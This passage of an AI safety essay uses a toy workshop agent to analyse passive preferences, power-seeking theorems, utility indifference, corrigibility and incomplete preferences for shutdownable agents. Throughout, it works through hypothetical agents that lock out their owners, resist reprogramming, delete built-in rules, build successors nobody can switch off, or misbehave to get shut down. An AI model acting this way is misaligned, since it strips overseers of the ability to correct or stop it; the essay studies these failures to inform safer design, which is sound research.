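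Another approach is to make the present count for more than the whole future. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* gives the general method, which is to reward whatever the policy does at each step by enough to outweigh all later rewards. The theorem rules this out by attaching value only to the final state, and without that restriction it would exclude no policy. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, gave a version for the twitching robot in which each step counts a third as much as the one before. The later steps together are then worth at most 1/3 + 1/9 + … = 1/2, which is less than the 1 available now. In the workshop, an agent that values waiting in this way gets 1.43 by waiting throughout and 0.50 by locking first. But the discount has to be steep, because over ten steps locking becomes the better choice once each step counts about 80% as much as the one before.

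### Other ways to keep people out

Several of these functions stop the agent from locking the door, but it may still prefer to keep people out. Suppose it can also stand with its back against the door, which counts as waiting but keeps everybody out while it stands there.

| What the agent values | Wait at the bench | Lock first, then wait | Wait against the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for each wait | 6.51 | 9 | 10 |
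| 1 for each wait, but nothing from the first departure on | 6.51 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 if it only waits while it is on | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 for each step spent on anything else | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 for waiting now, a third as much for each step after | 1.43 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 if it is on at step ten and there are no parts | 0.39 | 1 | 1 |

Under both the forfeiture rule and the steep discount, the agent goes to stand against the door, because it wanted to stay on all along and only lacked a permitted way to do so. An agent that values only an unbroken run of waits, or only tries to avoid penalties, has no reason to move from the bench.

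These two have other weaknesses. Suppose a fault makes the agent work at the first step. If its utility depends on an unbroken run of waits, it now gets 0 whatever it does, so it is indifferent between its remaining options and may well lock the door. The same happens under the forfeiture rule. The agent that is penalized for each departure recovers better, since it loses 1 and goes back to waiting.

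Now suppose that whoever comes in sets the agent to work for the remaining steps instead of switching it off. If the agent waits, it can expect 6.51 steps of waiting and 3.49 of working, for an expected penalty of 3.49. Locking the door first carries a penalty of 1, so the agent locks it to protect its future inactivity.

All of these functions go wrong somewhere because they make the agent care about its later acts. In the purest form of a preference about one's present act, the agent considers only that act at each step and has no interest in what it does next. Such an agent avoids all of these problems. It gains nothing by standing against the door, it resumes waiting after a fault, and it won't give up a wait now to secure more waits later. Its ranking of histories changes from one step to the next but satisfies the axioms at each step.

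### Being a twitching machine and valuing twitches

The difference between doing something and valuing it came up in the comments on Shah's essay. A reader objected that the twitching robot might be a threat after all, because it couldn't twitch if it broke down and might try to gain control of resources to prevent that. Shah agreed that a superintelligent agent trying to maximise its twitching would be a threat. But his robot is only a random-number generator connected to motors, and he hadn't used a utility function to define it. If it breaks down, it stops twitching, and we can say afterwards that it must have been maximising a function that assigned 1 to breaking down at that exact moment, but that function plays no part in choosing what the robot does.

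Taylor's version is more vulnerable to the objection, because it does specify what the robot maximises. The reader imagined damage that stopped this robot from twitching for a long time. The robot would then do whatever let it twitch again soonest, and might take over a repair drone. Taylor answered that this can't happen in the standard formal model, where every act is available at every step. For a model in which it could happen, she would find another function that fits a robot that always twitches. One such function favours twitching whenever possible and otherwise the first available act in alphabetical order. The reader replied that somebody can interfere with a real machine, for instance by cutting the connection to its motors.

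Taylor is right that a suitable function always exists, but the reader's objection matters more to a builder, who has to pick one function before knowing what will go wrong. A builder who gives the machine a preference for twitching now, or for waiting now, also needs to specify what it should prefer when that act isn't available. Otherwise, the machine may treat getting the act back as a goal.

It may also be hard to tell from behaviour which kind of machine one has. An agent that values waits but hasn't worked out that a locked door would protect them will wait for all ten steps, just like an agent that cares only about its present act. Mindermann and Armstrong argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we can't infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour without knowing how rational it is, even if we favour the simplest explanation.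 In the workshop, this uncertainty matters most when the agent becomes more capable, because an agent that values waits will lock the door once it understands that doing so protects them, while the other will carry on waiting.

Some ambiguity remains even if the agent never makes a mistake. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that, in a given environment, any set of policies that is optimal for a far-sighted agent is also optimal for some greedy agent, which looks only at its immediate reward. The two agents have different reward functions but behave the same. So an agent that locks the door so it can keep waiting undisturbed might look just like one that likes locked doors. An observer could distinguish them by changing the environment. If both agents knew that nobody would ever come in, the first would leave the door unlocked and the second would still lock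 it. One would need to run such a test before relying on an agent that has so far kept still.

### What counts as doing nothing

Waiting is the obvious way to do nothing in the workshop, but there isn't an obvious one for the driver on the motorway or any other agent already in the middle of something.

Suppose an agent is steering a car at 30 metres per second around a bend with a radius of 900 metres. If doing nothing means sending no signal to the steering, the wheel straightens, and within two seconds the car is about two metres off its line and partly out of its lane. If it means sending the same signal as before, the car follows the bend but keeps turning when the road straightens. If it means letting the journey continue as it was, the agent has to make constant small corrections to stay in its lane, so the option that changes least for the people in the car requires the most activity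 from the agent. The agent could also hand over to a passenger, but the passenger may be asleep.

In a parked car, all of these are equivalent, which is probably why inaction seems easy to define. The same is true in the workshop at the first step, but it may not remain true. Suppose that making a part involved heating metal in a furnace. An agent that started a part and then waited would leave the furnace burning. The default could be the world in which the agent never lit the furnace or the world in which it stops acting now, and these are different. Anyone designing a penalty for side effects has to make the same choice of baseline.

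How much this matters depends on the preference. An indifferent agent doesn't need a default. An agent with a favourite outcome needs a description of that outcome, and will take whatever act best secures it. But an agent that cares about its present act needs somebody to specify which act counts as doing nothing, and its behaviour is only as safe as that choice. If the designer picks "send no signal", the agent in the car will cause a crash while fully satisfying its preference.

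The choice of default can also make passivity too easy to achieve. If the designer counts staying in the lane as doing nothing, an agent can drive somebody home while remaining passive. There is nothing wrong with that, but we learn very little about the agent from calling it passive. Its behavior depends almost entirely on the default, and the designer has to know a lot about driving to specify it.

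### What each preference costs in usefulness

An indifferent agent is useful only by accident. If it acts at random, it makes an average of 2.9 parts in ten steps, and it won't match any of them to a drawing. A rule that breaks ties in favour of working would raise this to 6.51, but the agent's usefulness would then come from the rule. An excellent model of the world wouldn't help either, because the agent would have no reason to prefer a true answer to a false one.

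An agent with a favourite outcome can be useful when the job is to keep something as it is, such as keeping a room warm or records unaltered. But the preference that makes the agent good at this also gives it a reason to resist anyone who would interfere, including its owners when they change their minds. The workshop agent that wants an empty bench, for example, locks out the people who might want to make something on it.

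An agent that cares only about its present act is useless if it prefers waiting, but it could prefer working instead. If it scores 0 for working and −1 for anything else, and nothing after shutdown counts, it will work at every step and leave the door alone, as the builder wanted. It will produce a little over a quarter less than it would with the door locked. The agent isn't strictly passive, but it doesn't work for the sake of the parts.

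The builder might try to recover some of the lost output by making the agent value parts and dislike locking doors. A penalty of more than 2.49 parts would stop it from locking the door itself. But the penalty applies only to the agent's own action, so it would still benefit if somebody else locked the door. Leike and colleagues list a related problem, in which an agent creates other agents to help it achieve its goals. The agent that only wants to work at each step has no reason to get someone else to lock the door or to create other agents.

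The larger problem is that somebody must know which act is right. Even in the workshop, there are 29,524 histories after which the agent might have to act, and with twenty steps there would be about 1.7 billion. "Always work" covers all of them, but only because the workshop leaves out what the work involves. Krueger argued in the same comment that it is probably physically impossible to build an agent with an effectively random policy, since a table of its acts would be larger than the physical universe. He thought this left good arguments that intelligent systems will tend to have goals of some kind. Shah replied that one could still build the twitching robot. That answers the claim about what is possible, but the robot has a short description because it does nothing useful. It doesn't help to answer the harder question of whether a useful policy can have a short description that isn't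 a goal.

Builders might prefer to specify outcomes because, as Leike and colleagues assume, it is easier for many tasks to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. A customer can tell that a part fits without knowing how to make one. If she had to teach the agent by demonstration, she would need to know roughly the best way to make parts, and the agent would usually not become much better at it than she is. An agent that cares only about its acts has the same limitation if its preferences come from what people already know about those acts. Leike and colleagues mention yes-or-no questions as an exception, because checking the answer may be as hard as giving it, so specifying the right act takes the builder little extra work. But they expect evaluation to be easier again if the user also wants an explanation.

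## How small changes to its preferences make a passive agent act

Nobody gets an agent's preferences exactly right. A designer may overlook something, and training may leave behind a preference that nobody intended. How much this matters depends on the margin, which is how strong an added preference must be before a passive agent starts to act. Two agents that both wait for ten steps can have very different margins, and you can't tell which has the larger margin by watching them wait.

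### Indifference has no margin

Take an agent that values every outcome equally, and give it a slight liking for parts:

U = c + e × (number of parts),

where c is a constant. Waiting gives c, working throughout gives c + 6.51e and locking the door first gives c + 9e. For any e above 0, the agent locks the door. The scale of a utility function is arbitrary, so an agent with e = 0.000000001 has exactly the same preferences as one with e = 1. A faint liking doesn't lead to a faint effort, because the agent wants nothing else that could compete with it.

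A stray dislike of locking the door could stop the agent from doing it, but only if it outweighed the 2.49e the agent gains by locking the door instead of working throughout. A designer who relies on indifference therefore has to hope that the stray preferences are exactly zero or happen to cancel out.

Now suppose that each of n options starts with the same utility and gets a random error, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Exact ties then have probability zero, and each option is equally likely to get the largest error, so waiting is best with probability 1/n, whatever the size of the errors. With three acts to choose from, that probability is 1/3. If nobody ever came in, each of the 59,049 possible sequences of ten acts would lead to its own history, and waiting throughout would be best with probability 1/59,049. About 98% of the sequences include locking the door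 at some point.

Alex Turner, an AI researcher who proved several of the theorems discussed below, has made the same point about ties for any continuous distribution over reward functions. His argument assumes that the draw can give every state its own reward. If utility depends only on the number of parts, and no parts is the best number, then waiting and locking the door are tied whatever values are drawn, because both lead to an empty bench. So a tie can survive errors in the values, but not an error that makes utility depend on the door.

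### A strict preference for waiting

Suppose instead that the agent gets utility K if it does nothing but wait while it is on, and e for each part. Waiting gives K and locking first gives 9e, so the agent stays passive as long as e/K is at most 1/9. Waiting for a while and then locking is no better than locking first, because the agent still loses K and has less time to make parts.

With T steps, where T is at least six, locking yields T − 1 parts and the margin is 1/(T − 1), which is 1/19 at twenty steps and 1/99 at a hundred. The margin shrinks because K stays the same while the number of parts the agent can get grows. Greater ability has the same effect as more time. An agent that learns to make ten parts per step can get 90 parts in ten steps, so its margin falls to 1/90. It might wait reliably for years and then start to act without any change in its preferences.

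There are two ways to stop the margin from shrinking. One is to bound the added preference. If only the first three parts have value, the agent can never gain more than 3e by departing, and the margin stays at 1/3 however long the horizon. The other is to penalize each departure. An agent that loses K whenever it does anything but wait loses K for each part it obtains, so it stays passive as long as e is at most K, whatever the horizon.

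That second agent can also do what the builder wanted. With K = 1 and e between 1 and 1.40, it works at every step but doesn't lock the door, because the extra parts aren't worth the charge for locking. But at twenty steps, the top of the range falls to 1.10, so the builder would have to set e very precisely.

A strict preference is fairly robust to random errors. In the earlier case where nobody comes in, if each of the 59,049 plans gets an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the largest error will usually be a little over 4. So if waiting starts 7 ahead, it stays best more than 99 times in 100. Doubling the number of steps raises the number of plans to about 3.5 billion, but the largest error only to a little over 6. A consistent liking for parts is more dangerous than this noise because its effect grows with each part.

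The margin also protects only against departures, such as locking people out. It doesn't protect against the agent standing with its back against the door, which keeps everybody out but counts as waiting. Standing there gives K, just as waiting at the bench does. If we add a preference worth e for each step that the agent is on, waiting at the bench adds 6.51e and standing against the door adds 10e, so the agent goes to the door for any e above 0.

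### Why waiting can't have absolute priority

A designer who wants an unlimited margin might give waiting absolute priority, so that no number of parts would make the agent stop waiting. The agent would then consider parts only when choosing between options that keep its record of waiting intact.

Such an agent violates continuity. Consider three histories:

- A: the agent only waits, and somebody leaves a part on the bench.
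- B: the agent only waits, and the bench stays empty.
- C: the agent departs from waiting.

The agent prefers A to B and B to C. Continuity requires some gamble between A and C that is exactly as good as B. But any chance of C makes the gamble worse than B, and with no chance of C the gamble is just A, which is better than B. So no gamble is exactly as good as B, and no utility function represents these preferences. Any finite K sets a rate at which the agent would trade waiting for parts.

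Gustafsson found only something close to a money pump for continuity, so giving up this axiom may be less harmful than giving up the others. The practical problem is more serious. The agent would sacrifice any number of parts to reduce the chance of a future departure by one in a trillion. Almost every choice changes that chance a little, so parts would almost never affect its decisions. In the ten-step workshop, at most nine parts are at stake, so a K of 9e gives the designer everything that absolute priority would. Absolute priority makes a difference only when there is no limit on what the agent could get by acting.

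### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Researchers have proved general versions of these calculations. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) divide the world into regions, and the agent chooses an action for every region at each step. Some actions need resources, which the agent can gain in one region and use in another. The model is finite and deterministic, and the agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to each region's final state.

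Suppose people live in a region whose final state the agent doesn't care about, and the agent could take resources from there without a net loss. Then at least one of its best strategies involves taking them. If the resources would let it do strictly better elsewhere, all of its best strategies involve taking them. The last theorem covers an agent that does care about the region, but whose utility differs by at most Δu between the best and worst states there. It still takes the resources if they increase its utility elsewhere by more than Δu.

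This last result is about margins. The workshop involves chance, so it doesn't fit the model exactly, but the same reasoning applies. If the agent values an unlocked door at Δu and each part at e, it locks the door when the gain from locking, 2.49e, is greater than Δu. That gain is 10.2e at twenty steps and 89e at a hundred.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an agent can take resources both from where people live and from elsewhere. Plentiful resources elsewhere are therefore not enough to support some people's expectation that powerful AI systems will leave humanity alone. One would have to show that an agent would gain nothing overall by stripping the region where people live. They think this is implausible, because an average square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds roughly ten times as much energy in living matter.

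The theorems show that an agent indifferent to every region needs only a small added preference before it interferes. They predict little about the agent while it is completely indifferent, because every strategy, including taking resources, is then equally good for it. They also don't cover an agent that values its own waiting, because utility in the model depends only on final states.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) instead count reward functions in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent gets a reward for each state it visits and follows the best policy. They define a state's power, roughly, as how well the agent could do from there on average across many reward functions. Then they ask which acts are best for most of those functions.

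*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the counting with the video game Pac-Man. The player can run into a ghost and die, or stay alive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death gets the 10 in two of them and a fruit gets it in four, so staying alive is best twice as often as dying. The same is true of any three different values.

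Turner and colleagues say that an inequality holds for "most" reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements satisfy the inequality as satisfy its reverse. They prove that if the options after one act include a copy of the options after another, then under some further conditions the act with more options is best for most reward functions. It follows that, for agents that care about their average reward in the long run, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, because an agent that is shut down can end up in only one way, while one that stays on can end up in many.

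They also show that such an agent tends not to stay forever in any particular state, such as idling in the middle of a room. This is not specific evidence against passive agents, because it applies equally to every state in which the agent could remain. Any one destination is rarely better than all the others.

The workshop example is similar when the agent assigns a different value to each of the eleven possible totals, from zero parts to ten. If the highest value is on one of the eight totals from two to nine, the agent locks the door at once, because nothing else makes that total certain. If one part is best, the agent makes it at the first step and doesn't need the lock. If zero is best, waiting and locking are tied. If ten is best, the choice depends on the other values.

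Turner and Tadepalli show that the counting doesn't require perfect decisions. They call a way of making decisions retargetable from A to B if, whenever its settings lead to A, they can be rearranged to lead to B. If n different rearrangements always do this and never produce the same settings twice, at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A. They give the example of an agent that ignores its settings and always chooses A, which is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

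A weak agent may also fail to be retargetable. In the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the learning algorithm DQN doesn't explore well enough to leave the first room, so no reward function of the kind Turner and Tadepalli consider can make it leave. Algorithms that explore better can find the other rooms, and different rewards will send them there. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms are generally more retargetable. If so, the fact that an agent stayed put when it could do little else is weak evidence that its preferences are passive.

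They also distinguish retargeting over final outcomes from retargeting over acts, and consider the second less worrying but less useful. If we assign three different values to the acts of waiting, working and locking, locking is best in only a third of the possible arrangements, the same as waiting, so an agent that cares only about its present act has no particular tendency to lock the door.

### Do the counts apply to preferences that somebody chose?

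In the classic statement of instrumental convergence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that certain things, such as resources, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals, so a wide range of agents will probably pursue them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes this inference because agents have several goals and aren't always willing to pursue one at the expense of the rest. For example, the workshop agent with K = 100 and e = 1 would like the nine parts it could get by locking the door, but it still waits.

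The result also depends on which preferences are counted. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* suggests calling a class of policies instrumentally convergent if it contains the best policy for at least 90% of a filtered set of utility functions. Eight of the eleven totals guarantee locking, which falls short of that threshold, but with 29 steps 27 of the 30 totals do, which meets it. Both figures assume that each total is equally likely to be the favourite and that the agent cares only about totals.

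Even if an agent's desires are drawn at random, the case for particular instrumental goals may be modest. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow finds that such an agent will be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, and give it more choices later. He finds no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concludes that these results at best weakly support the prediction of an existential catastrophe. Locking the door leaves less to chance and keeps more totals within reach, so two of the three biases push the agent towards it. The workshop is therefore a particularly favourable case for instrumental convergence, and other ways of gaining influence may not resemble it.

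Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals. But the claim may not predict much, he argues, because one can't always rank options by power without knowing something about the agent's goals. In the workshop, locking the door lets the agent be sure of any total up to nine but rules out ten, so whether it gives the agent more power depends on how much ten matters. Tarsney thinks the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. If the agent could lock the door without using up a step, it could be sure of any total from none to ten, and the ranking would no longer depend on its goals.

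Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, examines what these theorems imply about how likely AI is to threaten humanity soon. Designers don't pick preferences by rearranging values at random, so a count of rearrangements doesn't give the probability that a real agent will seek power. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that some rearrangements may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

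The counts are most relevant when a designer fails to give the agent the intended preferences. If such errors were spread evenly over all rearrangements of the agent's values, most would produce an agent that locks the door. But the margin is a better guide than the count to the effect of likely errors, because a designer who sets K to 100 is more likely to end up with 90, or with an unintended liking for parts, than with the values of waiting and working swapped.

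### One open-ended preference among many

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an agent with many easily satisfied preferences is still dangerous if just one of its preferences is open-ended, meaning that more is always better.

Suppose the workshop agent has ten modest wishes, such as a warm room and a swept floor. Each is worth 1 and is satisfied whether or not the door is locked. If we then add e for each part, the modest wishes contribute 10 to both sides of the comparison and cancel out, so the agent locks the door for any e above 0. The argument is right in this case, and adding a thousand more modest wishes wouldn't change the result.

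Only a preference that conflicts with locking the door can help stop the agent from locking it. Suppose the agent also values the door staying unlocked at 1. At ten steps, it leaves the door alone as long as e is at most 0.40. At twenty steps the limit is 0.098, and at a hundred it is 0.011. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* is right that agents don't always pursue one goal at the expense of the others. But when an agent can keep gaining more from one goal and not from the others, it will eventually sacrifice the others unless something limits what it can gain.

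A competing preference can offset an open-ended one if it is open-ended too. If the agent loses w for every step spent behind a locked door, it won't lock the door as long as w is at least e, because it can gain at most one part per step. The argument therefore shows that a designer can't rely on a fixed reward for good behaviour to hold back an open-ended preference, not that such a preference always outweighs the others.

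Easily satisfied preferences aren't entirely safe either. If the agent values only the first three parts, locking the door first guarantees all three, while starting work immediately yields an average of 2.71. With no competing preference, the agent locks the door for the extra 0.29. Unlike in the open-ended case, any competing preference worth more than 0.29e will stop it from locking the door, however long the horizon.

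### Purging, rewriting and successors

So far the agent has kept its other preferences, but it might get rid of them. A commenter on Shah's essay, apparently the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, suggested that if an AI is even partly goal-directed, that part will tend to remove behaviour that doesn't serve its goal. Shah thought this seemed right, but said that a theorem would need some assumption about the rest of the AI. AI Impacts makes a weaker claim, that coherence arguments arguably imply some pressure towards more goal-directedness in a system that already has a little.

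The most important assumption is whether the agent values the behaviour it would be removing. Suppose an agent values only parts, but a built-in rule stops it from locking the door, and it can remove the rule by using one step. It has a 90% chance of still being on after that step. It can then lock the door and make eight parts, so removing the rule yields 7.2 parts on average. Obeying the rule yields 6.51, so the agent removes it. If it had eight steps or fewer in total, it would make more parts on average by obeying. The rule isn't one of the agent's preferences, so the agent places no value on keeping it.

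The result is different if the agent gets K for an unbroken run of waits. The agent judges any change to its preferences by its current ones, under which losing K is a loss. Deleting its preference for waiting is a slower way of giving up K to make parts. So being able to rewrite itself doesn't reduce its margin, and it has no reason to delete any of its preferences as long as e/K is at most 1/9.

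An agent that cares about its present act is more vulnerable. Suppose that at each step it gets K for waiting now and e for each part that anybody makes from now on, but gives no weight to its own later waits. If e is less than K, it knows that it will prefer waiting at every later step, so locking the door now would achieve nothing, and working now would gain only e. It therefore waits, and its margin is 1. But if it can spend one step turning itself into an agent that values only parts, it gives up a single K for an average of 7.2 parts, and it will do this once e/K is above 0.14. At twenty steps the threshold is 0.06. This agent has no interest in its future behaviour, which made it the hardest to lead astray when it had no liking for parts, but also means that it won't protect its future passivity once it has even a moderate goal.

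An agent can achieve the same thing by building a successor, without any rewriting. Suppose another room has one spare machine. Starting it takes one step. It then makes a part at every remaining step, and nobody can switch it off. The table gives the largest e at which each agent stays passive when K = 1.

| What the agent gets for waiting | Ten steps, no spare machine | Ten steps, spare machine | Twenty steps, spare machine |
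|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for an unbroken run of waits | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| −1 for each departure | 1 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 1 for waiting now, nothing for later waits | 1 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

Penalizing each departure worked well only because making many parts took many departures. With the spare machine, one departure is enough, and the agent can go back to waiting while the machine makes the parts. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make a similar point about agents that accept any plan that is good enough. Such an agent may still build a powerful sub-agent that pursues outcomes, because that is a very reliable way to reach the required standard.

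The agents also react differently when someone else tries to change them. An indifferent agent has no reason to stay indifferent, so if a visitor offers to make it value parts, it accepts or resists only by chance. An agent that gets K for an unbroken run of waits has a reason to resist. If whoever comes in would reprogram it to work, waiting at the bench gives it only a 39% chance of K, while standing against the door makes K certain. It will stand against the door even if the visitor is its owner, coming to correct a mistake in its preferences.

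## Not caring about one thing: shutdown, indifference and incomplete preferences

An agent that values its own waiting may lock its owner out. A builder could require less passivity by letting the agent want parts and making it passive only about whether somebody switches it off. It would then work at every step and have no reason to lock the door. A designer can try to achieve this by compensating the agent for shutdown exactly enough to make it indifferent, or by giving it no preference between shorter and longer working lives.

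### Compensating the agent for shutdown

Armstrong proposed compensation in 2010 under the name utility indifference. It adds a correcting term to the agent's utility function, so that shutting down is always worth exactly as much to the agent as carrying on. Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong analysed the idea in *Corrigibility* (2015). They call an agent corrigible if it meets four demands, which Thorstad lists in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). The agent tolerates or assists people who try to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes.

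In the workshop, let the agent get c for each step it loses by being off. If it works throughout, it is on for 6.51 steps on average and loses the other 3.49, so its expected utility is

6.51 + 3.49c.

Locking first still gives 9, so the agent leaves the door unlocked only if c is at least 0.713. Above c = 1, a lost step is worth more to the agent than a part, so it would rather be off. The lower limit on c is 1 minus 1/(expected lost steps), so it rises with the length of the job.

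| Steps | Expected lost steps, working throughout | Lowest c that keeps the door unlocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.49 | 0.713 |
| 20 | 11.22 | 0.911 |
| 100 | 90.00 | 0.989 |

The range exists only because locking the door takes a step. If the agent could lock it while working, it would do so for any c below 1.

Too much compensation instead makes the agent seek its own shutdown. If it has ten steps and can spend one ringing for somebody to switch it off, it rings at once when c is above 1.18. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an earlier model of such an agent, which seeks shutdown as soon as it can. Some researchers would use this desire deliberately, by having the agent earn its shutdown through useful work. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, object that the agent might behave badly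 on purpose to make people turn it off, or do serious harm to ensure that nobody could turn it on again.

A fixed c also goes out of date. If the agent learns to make ten parts per step while c stays at 1, the compensation covers only a tenth of its loss, so the agent locks the door. Armstrong's correcting term avoids this because it depends on what the agent expects to gain by continuing.

But the designer still has to decide when to measure that expectation. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a naive version, which gives the agent whatever it would expect once it had reached the situation where shutdown is possible. The agent may then have a reason to avoid that situation. Suppose every visitor, even one who leaves the switch alone, would disturb the tools so badly that the agent made only half a part per step afterwards. The naive version sets c at 0.5, and the agent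 locks the door, because it would expect only 6.51 + 3.49 × 0.5 ≈ 8.26 if it didn't. The paper suggests instead giving the agent what it would have expected if it had avoided shutdown.

### What exact compensation leaves out

Soares and his co-authors pointed out that even perfect compensation gives the agent no reason to keep the switch working. At c = 1, the agent gets 10 by working throughout, whether or not the switch works. If a wire in the switch comes loose and mending it takes a step, the agent gets only 9 by mending it, so it leaves the wire loose. If it could use the wire to make an eleventh part, it pulls the wire out. The agent has zero margin, as a totally indifferent agent does, but only on this one matter, and it fails the last two of the four demands.

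It also plans as if nobody will switch it off. Suppose it could spend seven steps building a machine and then make four parts at each of the last three steps. With compensation, this plan is worth 12 to the agent and ordinary work is worth 10, so it builds the machine. But the compensation exists only in the agent's utility function, and the owner gets only the parts. The owner can expect 5.18 parts from this plan and 6.51 from ordinary work, because more often than not somebody switches the agent off before the machine is ready.

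### A gap in place of a tie

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) generalizes the difficulty with two theorems, one from *Corrigibility* and one of his own. They show that under innocuous-looking conditions an agent will rarely lack a preference about when it shuts down. If it is exactly indifferent between a short working life and a long one, any improvement to the long one gives it a reason to resist shutdown, and any improvement to the short one gives it a reason to seek shutdown. But both theorems assume that the agent's preferences are complete. An agent with incomplete preferences can have a preferential gap between the two lives, meaning that it prefers neither and still prefers neither after a small improvement to one of them.

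Thornley prefers mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, but he has no preference between either one and pistachio. No utility function can represent this, because pistachio would need the same number as both kinds of mint. Gaps in preference like this are common, but they have limits. If somebody put raisins in the mint, Thornley would choose the pistachio. For shutdown he wants a gap without limits, so that the agent never prefers a longer life, however much that life is improved. The designer doesn't need to find an exact number to create such a gap.

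### Trading without a sure loss

The standard objection to gaps in preferences is a money pump. Suppose somebody has an apple and a cent. They have no preference between an orange and an apple, whether or not the cent comes with the apple. A trader offers them an orange for the apple and the cent, and then offers the apple back for the orange. Neither swap goes against a preference, so they may accept both. If they do, they end up with just the apple, which they rank below what they started with.

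The economist Truman Bewley's inertia rule prevents this. Under this rule, an agent with several rankings of its options leaves the status quo only for something better on every ranking, so no series of swaps can end in a loss. The person with the apple and the cent keeps them. But the rule needs a status quo, and Thornley notes that some choices have no obvious one. An agent that considers only one swap at a time can also miss gains. Suppose it starts with just the apple, and the trader would give it an orange for the apple and then an apple and a cent for the orange. It refuses the first swap and never gets the cent.

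Sami Petersen, who has written on Thornley's proposal, devised a choice rule that considers whole plans. Before the first trade, the agent discards any plan that it ranks below another available plan. It chooses freely among the rest, and it never goes back to a plan it has discarded. In the money pump there are three plans:

- Refuse both swaps and keep the apple and the cent.
- Accept the first swap and keep the orange.
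- Accept both swaps and end with the apple alone.

The agent prefers an apple and a cent to an apple alone, so it discards the plan of accepting both swaps. It can toss a coin to choose between the other two plans. If it takes the orange, it refuses to swap the orange for the apple. The rule also works in the example with the missed cent, because there the agent discards the plan of keeping the apple it started with.

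This makes the agent's choices depend on the past. An agent that was given the orange could swap it for the apple, but one that traded an apple and a cent for it could not. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because both agents have the same options from that point on. Thornley replies that a designer needs to know only whether an agent can make a plan and stick to it, and clearly it can. His *There are no coherence theorems* argues more generally that no theorem forces an agent to choose between maximising expected utility and following dominated strategies, since an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid both.

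An agent with gaps in its preferences violates completeness, so it isn't coherent in the sense of satisfying all four axioms. With a rule like Petersen's, it is coherent in a weaker sense, because it never ends up with something it ranks below what it could have had.

### A committee with a veto

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI researcher John Wentworth compared an agent with gaps in its preferences to a committee. Each member has its own utility function. The committee makes a change only if nobody objects, so Bewley's rule amounts to requiring unanimity.

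Such a committee could do what the builder wants in the workshop. Suppose one member values parts and the other values an unlocked door. Neither objects to working, so working becomes the status quo. If the first member then proposes locking the door, the second vetoes it, however many parts are at stake. The margin therefore depends only on the second member, no matter how highly the first values parts. If a mistake makes the second member value parts too, its margin shrinks as the job gets longer, as it did for the single agent that valued an unlocked door.

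Wentworth and David Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that the members would do better to make a deal beforehand. Suppose the agent will get one of two jobs, with equal probability. In the first, which lasts a hundred steps, locking the door would give the first member 89 more parts but reduce the second member's utility by 1. In the other, propping open a second door would give the first member one part fewer but raise the second member's utility by 2. If they wait to see which job they get, whichever member would lose from the change will veto it. If they agree in advance to make whichever change comes up, the first member gains 44 parts on average and the second gains 0.5 units of utility. Both therefore agree, and the agent locks the door if it gets the long job. It now acts like a single maximiser that values one unit of the second member's utility at some fixed amount between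 half a part and 89 parts.

Wentworth and Lorell therefore expect agents with gaps to tend towards complete preferences. A veto is more stable if the member that holds it wants nothing the others could offer in exchange. Petersen presented his rule as a reply and proved that it prevents dominated strategies, but he was less sure whether an agent that followed it would come to act as if its preferences were complete. In this example, the rule discards the plan to veto both changes, because both members prefer the deal. It still permits a plan that never locks the door, but doesn't require one.

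### Preferences only between histories of equal length

Thornley proposes agents with preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST-agents), where a trajectory's length is the number of steps before shutdown. Such an agent can prefer a ten-step trajectory with more parts to one with fewer, but it has no preference between a ten-step trajectory and a nine-step one, however many parts either contains. Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X, and lacks a preference between them if it would choose at random.

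Thornley argues that this doesn't mean the agent would resist shutdown half the time, because a competent agent never chooses between one definite length and another. Whatever action it considers, it gives every possible length at least a small probability, since no later evidence could change its mind about a length it had given zero probability. Its choices are therefore between lotteries over the same lengths.

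Thornley then assumes that an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. If an ice-cream shop spins a wheel to choose your flavour, and you have no preference among the flavours on it, you wouldn't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. Likewise, a POST-agent won't give anything up to shift probability from one trajectory length to another. Thornley calls this property neutrality. He thinks that resisting shutdown almost always means giving something up, so a neutral agent won't resist.

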